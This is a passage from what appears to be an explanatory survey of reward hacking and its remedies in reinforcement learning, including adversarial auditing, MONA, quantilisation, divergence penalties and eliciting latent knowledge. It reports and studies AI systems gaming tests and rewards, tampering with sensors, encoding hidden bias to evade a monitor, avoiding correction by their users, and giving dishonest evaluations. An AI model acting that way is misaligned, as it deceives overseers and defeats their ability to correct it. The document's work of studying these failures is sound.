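A retrained reward model is again a fixed target. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate classifier, the Auditor, to detect cheating. It also trains a policy, the Hacker, to get high scores without being detected, while the Auditor learns from the Hacker's answers. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, which contain more information than the final score.

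Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is a cheat, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to choose examples. For each question, they already have an answer that people preferred and one that people rejected. They select the Hacker's answers by

suspicion = (1 − alignment) × excess score

The excess score measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Alignment measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, within the reward model's internal representation. If the preferred answer scores 3, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 5, the excess score is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. The suspicion is then 0.8 if the alignment is 0.2, but an alignment of 1 makes it zero however high the Hacker's answer scores.

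When the real policy is trained later, each answer's reward is multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate of how likely the answer is to be genuine. In one test, these estimates averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for cheating ones, although the reward model scored the two groups almost equally. With a power of 2, a genuine answer with the average estimate for its group would keep about 79 per cent of its reward, and a cheating one about 4 per cent.

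Beigi and colleagues compared this with the method from Bukharin and colleagues on three kinds of gaming. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Gives in to a user who disagrees | Average answer length (tokens) | Games programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained by the method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
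| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor roughly halved the gaming of tests compared with the earlier method, and the share of problems solved correctly rose slightly, from 37.3 to 38.4 per cent. But the gaming rate was still almost five times what it had been before reinforcement learning. GPT-4 classified which programs counted as gaming, so the gaming rates exclude any cases it missed.

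The Auditor does not learn during this last stage. Beigi and colleagues expect it to remain reliable because the Hacker's attempts to evade it tested it harder than ordinary training would. This is plausible for policies about as capable as the Hacker, but a more capable policy might find cheats that the Hacker never tried.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Instead of searching for errors one at a time, a system can consider every reward function that fits the available evidence and choose the action whose lowest score is highest. Suppose two candidates fit the evidence:

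| Action | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The cautious choice is B, which earns at least 0.6 whichever candidate is right. A system that averaged over the two candidates would also choose B if it considered them equally likely. If it gave candidate 1 a probability of 0.8, it would choose A, which averages 0.8 compared with 0.68 for B, while the cautious system would still choose B.

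Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put both rules into one formula:

cautious score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

When β is very large, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If candidate 1 has a probability of 0.8, the formula gives A the higher value when β is 1 (0.70 against 0.68) and B the higher value when β is 0.5 (0.68 against 0.59).

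The candidates have to come from somewhere. One source is the set of reward models that are statistically compatible with the human comparisons, as in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). Another is the reward function that the designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat that function as evidence about what the designer wants, in the light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

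probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. If two possible true rewards agree on the value of every behaviour in the training environment, we cannot tell from the written reward which one the designer meant.

In one example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target, preferably by dirt paths rather than grass, and doesn't think of lava because the training maps contain none. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through any lava it meets. The cautious robot treats rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it as equally plausible, so it goes around.

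Another version resembles the problem of unreliable sensors. Two sensors agree during training, but later some squares register as the target on one and as grass on the other. The cautious robot goes to a square that registers as the target on both.

The same reasoning would help in the vault, where "reward the diamond" and "reward the picture of the diamond" both fit the past rewards, as Cohen's distal and proximal models do. Taping up a photograph earns 1 under the second and 0 under the first, while guarding the diamond does well under both. A cautious planner would therefore guard the diamond even without knowing which reward its owners intended. But it would have to treat its reward as evidence of what they intended, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not do.

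The list of candidates must also include something close to the true reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. If it contained only rewards defined on camera images, the photograph would score as well as the diamond under all of them. Caution can also rule out good outcomes. Their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also warns that too much pessimism makes training discard good policies.

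The cautious choice can even depend on where the zero is set on each candidate's scale. Subtracting 10 from all of candidate 1's scores leaves their order unchanged, but it makes candidate 1's score the lowest for every option, so the cautious choice becomes A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's scores from a reference point, such as the average result in training.

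Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, offer a guarantee for a broader set. They consider all rewards whose correlation with the observed reward is r over the situations that a known reference policy visits. If the true reward is in this set, then

gain in true reward ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the new policy's gain in observed reward, and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and P is 1, the lower bound on the gain is 0.2 when D is 2 and −0.4 when D is 5, so in the second case the new policy may be worse than the reference.

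The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits. If the reference policy never tapes a photograph over the lens, the correlation does not limit how bad the result of doing so could be. The developers also need some cases where they know the true reward to estimate r.

### When every candidate has an opposite

Now suppose nothing rules out the opposite of each candidate, 1 − R.

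| Action | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Opposite of 1 | Opposite of 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No action can now guarantee more than 0.5, because any action that scores above 0.5 under one candidate reward scores below 0.5 under its opposite, as in the twin worlds of the No Free Lunch theorem. B still has the highest minimum, but the cautious system can guarantee a higher expected score by choosing at random between A and C. If it picks C with probability 0.59, its expected score is at least 0.47 under all four rewards, but it is then doing roughly what an ignorant system would do.

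Human comparisons normally rule out rewards that reverse people's preferences. If people prefer a picture of the diamond to a picture of an empty pedestal, a reward that ranks the empty pedestal higher does not fit the data. But this is only as reliable as the labels, because worst-case planning uses the information in them carefully but adds none.

### Who confirms the error?

The adversary's search depends on labels in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it submits 1,000 examples as errors, of which 900 are bad if the adversary is reliable and 500 if it is unreliable. A good labeller judges 95 per cent of both good and bad examples correctly, while a fooled labeller recognises only 10 per cent of the bad ones.

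| Adversary | Labelling | Bad examples approved | Good examples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Good labeller | 45 | 5 |
| Reliable | Fooled labeller | 810 | 5 |
| Unreliable | Automatic rule: all are bad | 0 | 500 |
| Unreliable | Good labeller | 25 | 25 |

A reliable adversary works as Amodei and colleagues intended when the labeller is good. But if the labeller can be fooled, the adversary will collect the most convincing fakes and the labeller will approve them. Training on 810 such labels would probably leave the reward worse than if nobody had searched.

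Bukharin and colleagues found signs of this when they used a language model to judge their attacks. People confirmed 83 per cent of the attacks on one reward model, but the largest Llama model confirmed only 24 per cent. The attacked reward model was also built on Llama, so shared errors may partly explain the gap. On another reward model, the same judge confirmed 82 per cent and people confirmed 79 per cent. The judge may also have been fooled less often than the 24 per cent suggests, since an attack counted only if the judge rejected it in both orders of presentation.

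Showing the labeller how the system got its result can help. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 recorded attempts by AI agents and found reward hacking in 314 of them. The agents typically did legitimate work before they cheated, so checking only the starting conditions or the final answer would have missed the cheating. A record of the whole run shows more, but the vault's owners could not follow many of their AI's plans even if they saw every step.

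An unreliable adversary does little harm beyond wasting the labeller's time if a good labeller checks its examples. With automatic labels, its mistakes go straight into the reward. This can happen in the loop used by Bukharin and colleagues, because the adversary is maximising a flawed score. An original answer that the reference model wrongly scores low would give the adversary as much reward as gibberish, and the labelling rule would mark it as bad. People did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on two of the three leading reward models, though some of those answers may have been equal in quality to the ordinary ones.

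Much of the Auditor's success also came from the choice of examples. When Beigi and colleagues picked its examples of cheating at random, the trained policy gamed 39.6 per cent of the programming tests, instead of 18.4 per cent. They note that the method may not catch failures that follow the preferred direction or come from faults in the human preferences. If raters had always preferred a picture of a diamond, real or fake, a better fake would have alignment near 1 and suspicion near 0.

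An adversary can also miss errors. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes how developers cleaned up their programming tasks and then ran a "hack agent" to look for remaining leaks. They closed the leaks it found and repeated the process until it could no longer cheat in any task. This shows only that the tasks are safe from that agent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tests its repaired graders against stronger agents that took no part in the repairs. It also checks that honest solutions still pass, because a grader that rejects everything would withstand every attack.

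### Errors that are easier to confirm than to find

The best argument for an adversary is that many errors are hard to find but obvious once pointed out. Suppose one answer in 100,000 exposes a serious fault in the reward by scoring highly even though its middle is gibberish. A person who reads 1,000 answers at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. An adversary that searches for high-scoring oddities can show it to the person first, and the person can spot the gibberish at a glance. The adversary doesn't have to be trustworthy for this to work, because the person judges the example directly.

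This approach suits programming tasks especially well. If the adversary claims that a certain trick passes the tests, the developer can try it on a task where the submitted code plainly does nothing, and a pass proves that the grader is wrong.

Developers can sometimes arrange to know the answer in advance, even where a labeller would be fooled. The vault's owners could take the diamond to a bank and challenge the adversary to make the camera show it in the empty vault. If the adversary succeeds, it exposes an error, however convincing the picture, because the owners know the diamond is at the bank. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to mathematical reasoning. A generator alters a correct step to make it wrong, and a reward model has to detect the error. Their rewards still depend on whether the altered step really is wrong, so someone or something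 has to check it.

Such rehearsals reveal the error, but the owners may still be unable to correct it by retraining. If the fake produces exactly the same readings as the real diamond, as the glass copy does, the reward model receives identical inputs with opposite labels and can only lower its score for both. The owners would have to add a different kind of sensor, and the adversary could then search for a way to fool that one.

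## Can harm be limited without knowing the true reward?

Developers can limit harm without knowing the true reward if they can trust something else, such as an overseer's judgement of plans, an earlier policy, or the assumption that false readings are rare. One strategy is to change the training so that the system gains nothing by tampering. The other is to accept that some readings are false and keep the system from pursuing high readings too hard.

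### Asking about one action and taking another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system takes an action and receives feedback on that same action. If the action corrupts the feedback, the corrupted number counts in its favour. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link. Their feedback is a person's approval of an action, which should already reflect the action's long-term consequences, so the system only has to choose the action with the highest approval now. Each step of training works like this:

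1. The policy draws an action and, independently, a second action called the query. Both may turn out to be the same.
2. The system carries out the action and asks the person to rate the query.
3. The rating arrives, possibly altered by what the action did.
4. Training uses the rating to make the query more or less likely in future.

Suppose the vault's owners send their ratings down a cable. The AI can guard the diamond, which they rate 1, or splice the cable, which they rate 0 but which adds 10 to the rating that arrives. With ordinary feedback, splicing scores 10 and guarding scores 1. Now suppose the feedback is decoupled and the policy does each half the time. Half of all ratings then arrive 10 points too high, whatever the query was:

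average rating of guarding = 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

average rating of splicing = 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Guarding is still ahead by 1, as it would be with an intact cable. The general proof works the same way. The corruption depends on the action, the direction of the update depends on the query, and the policy draws the action and query independently. The average effect of the corruption is therefore its average size multiplied by the average direction of the updates. That average direction is zero because the probabilities of all queries must still add up to 1.

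This proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every rating, whatever the query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The worst exception is an action that raises only its own rating. If splicing adds 10 to ratings of splicing and nothing to ratings of guarding, and the policy splices with probability p, then splicing's average rating is 10p, and training favours it once p exceeds 0.1. They suspect that a guarantee could still hold if such actions are rare enough, but they have not proved one.

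The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counts as tampering if the feedback reading is ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
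| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval and short-sightedness. An agent with ordinary approval made no detour to reach the blocks, but it threw a block if it happened to pass one. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. A Q-learning version was less successful, and its tampering rate was 12 per cent with decoupling and 26 per cent without.

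The detector stopped 98 per cent of episodes when tested on an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time. Decoupled approval needed an excellent overseer instead of a detector. Its ratings came from a network trained on the true reward, and a human overseer would have to judge actions that mostly never happen.

### Planning with the current reward function

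A system that plans ahead might also rewrite the program that computes its reward. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, which is to score every imagined future with the program as it stands now:

ordinary planner: total of the rewards that each future version of the program would give

current-reward planner: total of the rewards that today's program would give

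If today's program rewards diamonds, it gives a score of zero to a future with a rewritten program and no diamonds. The agent therefore has no direct reason to rewrite the program, but it may have a reason to stop its owners from correcting the program. In one of the paper's grids, the program wrongly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later actions avoids the user and gathers rocks.

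Another version of the agent plans as though it will always follow its current program. It has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, so it receives the correction and gathers the diamonds. However, it may waste some work by carrying rocks to the goal and then having to remove them.

The argument requires the program to stay private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the program, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The program must also score the state of the world, not its own later settings.

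An agent could instead plan for corrections by working out which reward function its users would have chosen if it had followed a harmless fixed policy. It would then gain nothing by manipulating them into choosing an easier goal. However, it might still have an incentive to learn more about their preferences, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it could do this by interrogating them forcefully.

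All these designs protect the reward function but not its inputs, so the agent would still receive full reward if a photograph were taped over the camera lens. The owners also have to trust the current program, or at least their future corrections to it.

### Rewarding each step by foresight

An agent that puts a photograph over the lens is rewarded only later, when the false readings arrive. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes cutting the connection between an early step and its later reward.

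ordinary training maximises: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA maximises: reward now + the overseer's approval now

The approval is a forecast of how useful the step will be. Suppose taping takes one night without reward and then yields 1 on each of the next 99 nights, while honest guarding yields 0.6 on each of the 100. Ordinary training favours taping by 99 to 60. Under MONA, the 99 later rewards do not count towards the first step, so training favours taping only if the owners approve of it. They can withhold approval without recognising the tampering, because they see no good reason for the AI to fetch a ladder and a roll of tape.

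Farquhar and colleagues use an influence diagram to prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The system still has an incentive to control the present approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what a step will do.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings. One is a small grid with two blocks, where the agent should push one block into a hole and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. An agent with a long horizon used one block to obstruct the camera's view and scored with both blocks, while the MONA agent scored once, as intended.

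In a programming task, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were valid but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training led to tests that were correct but very easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward, but its programs did better on tests it never saw.

The third setting best shows why detection is not enough. A model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. The applicant's nationality always predicted the answer that training rewarded, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide. The monitor hardly ever penalised these summaries. The model trained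 with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

The overseer's forecast must not depend on what actually happens, which rules out an obvious way to improve it. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the hidden code for nationality came back. But the forecasts need not be very accurate. In the grid, even with a lot of random error in the approvals, there was a planning horizon long enough for the agent to do the job but too short for it to block the camera.

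MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that simply lists the expected test outputs. A developer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be hard for a very capable system.

### Choosing at random from the good options

The second strategy needs no overseer. The Bayesian agent in Theorem 16 lost almost everything because it always settled on one favourite state, and that state could be a corrupt one. In the 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues replace the favourite with a random choice, using an idea called quantilisation:

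1. Visit every state at least once and note its reading.
2. List all states whose reading is at least some threshold.
3. Pick one at random from the list, go there and stay.

If at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/|S|), and in the long run

average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

For example, if at most 10 of 1,000 rooms are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. The theorem assumes that high rewards are common enough for at least 100 rooms to reach it. Even if all 10 corrupt rooms are among them and worth nothing, the robot has at least a 0.9 chance of picking a sound room, which is worth at least 0.9. It therefore earns at least 0.81 per step on average, and its regret is at most 0.19. With a higher threshold, the sound rooms that qualify would be better, but fewer rooms would qualify, so the corrupt ones would make up a larger share.

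| Share of states that are corrupt | Threshold | Regret per step is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The bound in the last row guarantees nothing, because no policy can lose more than 1 per step. With two corrupt rooms in 1,000, the bound is 0.09, while the Bayesian agent could lose 0.999.

The system has to choose randomly among outcomes, not actions. Suppose 99 doors lead to a room with a false reading of 1, and one door leads to a room with an accurate reading slightly below 1. A system that prefers high readings but sometimes opens a door at random will nearly always end up in the room with the false reading. The quantiliser picks each room with equal probability.

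Here the designers have to trust that corruption is rare, which is difficult to establish. In the vault, the "states" would be something like the possible end results of the AI's plans. There may be far more ways to produce a picture of the diamond than to guard it really well, and a more capable AI will find more ways to produce the picture. In the theorem, the system also visits every state before it chooses, which is unacceptable if one of those states is an open vault with a thief inside.

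Some of these difficulties disappear if the system selects from the behaviour of a trusted policy instead of from a list of states. If it picks at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent of what the trusted policy would do, no kind of behaviour can become more than 100 times as common as it is under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy tampers once in a million attempts, the system would tamper at most once in 10,000, however high the tampering scores.

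### Staying close to a trusted policy

A more common way to use a trusted policy is to penalise the new policy for departing from it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain when this should help. Designers usually choose a reward that tracks what they want in ordinary circumstances. In normal driving, for instance, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But in the paper's experiments, simulated self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

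Let r be the correlation between the observed and true rewards in the situations that the base policy (the trusted one) visits. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

As in the guarantee from Liu and colleagues, P is the gain in observed reward and D is the departure from the base policy. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and P is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.19 when D is 2, but it could fall by as much as 0.43 when D is 5. The bound from Liu and colleagues is slightly tighter, at 0.2 and −0.4. Both bounds reach zero when D is about 2.8, so the tighter bound doesn't guarantee an improvement in any case where the other fails to.

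D is the chi-squared divergence, which here compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Developers of language models usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policies' choices in each situation instead. Small differences in these choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

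Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. Higher numbers are better, and all of them measure true reward.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
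| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

Without a penalty, training made every policy worse than the one it started from. The tomato grid most resembles the vault, because one of its squares makes all the plants look watered. However, these figures use the penalty strength that worked best in each case, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength this way.

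Because the method from Liu and colleagues optimizes for the worst case, its penalty grows without limit as r approaches zero. At an r of 0.3, the multiplier on the penalty is about 3.2, compared with 0.95 in the earlier method. In five simulated environments, its policies had higher worst-case reward than the earlier method's. In one version, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so designers can see which features the worst case depends on.

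Both the older and newer guarantees cover only situations that the base policy sometimes reaches, and both rely on that policy being acceptable. If the vault's old AI already taped up photographs, a penalty for departing from its policy would help preserve that behavior.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail even with a good base policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the observed reward as the true reward plus an error. How often the base policy produces very large errors depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

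Suppose the chance of an error of at least t is 1/t³ under the base policy. A new policy could behave the same way except that it produces such errors slightly more often, with probability 10/t. Errors of at least t average 1.5t, so the new policy's average observed reward is about 15 higher, but its true reward need not be higher.

| Error of at least | Chance under the base policy | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
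|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger, so the penalty barely reflects the change. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying KL to the situations a policy reaches would not solve this. The chi-squared divergence grows as the errors get larger, which supports Laidlaw and colleagues' choice to use it. That protection depends on the errors having finite variance, as they do in this example. With even heavier tails, the chi-squared penalty could vanish too.

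Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true reward, the true reward rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided that the true reward has no upper limit. They also tested two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. When they searched for text that would fool one of them, the best example was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But errors in real reward models are probably related to quality, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

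Capping the reward prevents this failure. The vault's reward is never above 1, so a single false reading cannot outweigh a thousand accurate ones. But a cap does not stop the AI from falsifying every reading.

Being very selective has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that accepts any outcome whose observed reward is above some threshold. If the error has a heavy enough tail, the average true reward of the accepted outcomes falls back to the average for all outcomes as the threshold rises. The quantilisation theorem avoids this because it assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the number of false readings is limited.

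### What the protection costs

A penalty for departing from a base policy affects anything unusual, whether it is tampering or an excellent new idea. Suppose the base policy earns 0.6 for its normal behaviour and tapes up a photograph, for a reward of 1, once in 1,000 attempts. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy satisfies

new odds of taping = old odds × e^(0.4/β)

The AI then tapes in 0.7 per cent of attempts if β is 0.2, in 5 per cent if it is 0.1, and in 75 per cent if it is 0.05. An honest plan that was equally rare and also earned 1 would become just as common, so the developer can use this penalty to suppress both or allow both, but not to suppress only the taping.

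How much this matters depends on how good the base policy already is. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and blood glucose tasks. It achieved only 11 per cent in the pandemic task, because the base policy there was far from the best one.

Quantilisation sacrifices little reward when corruption is rare. If 1 per cent of states may be corrupt, the system accepts any state with an observed reward of at least 0.9. When all the readings are correct, it loses at most 0.1 per step compared with picking the best state. If 10 per cent may be corrupt, it could lose 0.32 per step, and the guarantee is much weaker.

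MONA gives up strategies that the overseer cannot follow. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. Giving up such moves would be pointless in Go, where the rules determine the winner and the reward cannot be wrong. Where the reward might be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that the overseer cannot understand could be brilliant, or it could be sensor tampering, such as putting a photograph over the camera lens.

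In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to do serious damage, except where even rare hidden failures are intolerable and the developer does not trust the monitor to find them all. They argue that training against a weak monitor leaves the failures it cannot detect, much as a weak antibiotic leaves the resistant bacteria. A vault with one irreplaceable diamond fits that exception, but an AI limited to plans its owners understand may be easier for a clever burglar to beat.

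## Can the system be made to report tampering it knows about?

No known training method guarantees that a system will report tampering it knows about. An AI that plans to tape a photograph over the lens has to predict what the camera will show afterwards, so it probably has the information its owners lack. Penalties, random choice and short planning horizons limit what the AI does with that information, but they don't make the AI report it. If the owners could ask the AI whether the picture was real and rely on the answer, they would have much less need for extra sensors or a jeweller.

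### What the predictor has to know

Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The knowledge is latent because it is somewhere in the system's calculations but not in anything people can see. The vault's AI chooses what to do using a learned predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions.

Suppose one sequence ends with a burglar carrying off the diamond while a photograph covers the lens. A predictor that didn't account for the photograph would forecast an image of an empty pedestal, so one that correctly forecasts an image of a diamond must account for it in some way. The owners' question is also simple, since people understand what it means for a camera to show something other than the room. The owners wouldn't need to know how the tampering worked, because the answer "no, the diamond is gone" would be enough to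 reject the plan.

This argument works best for a system that predicts events before it acts. A policy that first tampered by chance during training, and repeats the tampering because it scored well, may not represent the camera at all. It would then have no knowledge of the tampering to elicit.

To extract the predictor's knowledge, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in words. The owners can train it on easy cases, in which they let a weak AI run the vault so that they can follow everything it does and notice any clumsy tampering. They reward the reporter for matching their own answers, and hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things they cannot follow.

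### Two reporters with the same training score

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who watched the video would believe, and reports that.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference by supposing that the predictor and the people both use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. People might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the matching human value. The human simulator works from the actions and the video, without using the predictor's variables.

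Suppose the owners ask whether the diamond is in the vault:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Simple theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with clumsy tampering | Photograph with tape at the edges | No | No |
| Theft with skilful tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training covers only the first three rows, where the answers are identical. If the owners make even one predictable human mistake in labelling the training cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistake. An AI whose reward depended on the human simulator would gain from skilful tampering, just as it did when its reward depended on the camera.

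Christiano and colleagues have one researcher propose a training method and another look for a plausible situation in which it would fail. A single such situation is enough to reject the method. Their example uses a Bayesian network, which is much tidier than a real neural network, but they argue that a real system could well reason this way about some things, and that it would be strange for a method to work on messy systems but fail on a tidy one. Rejecting a method for a single failure is fair if the goal is a guarantee, but it doesn't tell us how often training would produce a human simulator.

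### Truthful answers and honest ones

The 2021 report expressed hope that a year's work would bring either significant progress or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which appeared in June 2026, gives a formal account of one difficulty. It describes the environment with causal influence diagrams, which designers can also use to look for tampering incentives.

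The paper defines an answer as truthful if it matches the world, and as honest if it gives the value the system considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and calls a player offside is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules their correct calls.

Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see what a system believes. But the paper proves that the honest answer and the true answer are the same for a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the question. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

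Peer prediction and similar schemes reward a judge for each report so that honesty is worthwhile at that moment. The aim here is instead a system that stays honest in later conversations, when no reward depends on what it tells the owners.

### An evaluator with predictable blind spots

One of the paper's examples is a model that reads code and reports whether it is correct. An engineer also judges the code, and the model earns 1 if it agrees with the engineer and 0 if it doesn't.

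Suppose the engineer misses one kind of bug nine times out of ten because it appears only when the inputs are very large, but the model can recognise it. The model then earns 0.9 on average for reporting code with this bug as correct and 0.1 for reporting it as incorrect.

Theorem 5.1 generalises this. An evaluator's mistake is "learnable" if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. An agent is "robustly capable" if it follows the highest-scoring policy in every situation under consideration. According to the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would give.

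In the proof, reward depends on agreeing with the evaluator, so the best policy is to give the verdict the evaluator is most likely to reach. A robustly capable agent follows that policy and also has an accurate picture of its environment. So when the evaluator is probably wrong, the agent gives an answer it doesn't believe.

Not every mistake has this effect. If the engineer mislabels a random tenth of all code, an honest answer still earns 0.9 on average and a dishonest one 0.1. If the engineer misses the bug with large inputs four times out of ten, reporting it earns 0.6 on average and hiding it earns 0.4. When the model is sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, dishonesty earns more only if the model can recognise cases where the evaluator is wrong more often than right.

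The theorem also describes an ideal limit. If the bug appears in 1 per cent of the training code, a model that always reports it honestly loses 0.8 on those cases, or an average of 0.008 per answer. Under the theorem, any such loss is a failure of capability, but a real training run might end before the model learned to avoid the loss.

The result also requires that the system makes one decision and receives one reward, that its best policy depends on the state of the world, and that its answer doesn't affect anything else that determines the reward. The last condition rules out a report that brings guards to the vault before the owners judge whether it was right. The result holds for "almost all" environments that meet these conditions. It also assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out the harder case where the system's concepts have no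 human equivalent.

### When every training label is right

Developers might respond by training only on code that the engineer can check completely, in the hope that good behaviour learned on these easy cases will carry over to hard ones.

Theorem 5.2 shows that flawless labels don't guarantee honesty either. If the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training, and the training method doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another, the method may produce an evaluation simulator, which reports what the evaluator would conclude. For example, a model that reports whether code is correct and a model that reports what an engineer would conclude about it can give the same answers throughout training. Their answers differ when someone has written code that hides its faults from the engineer.

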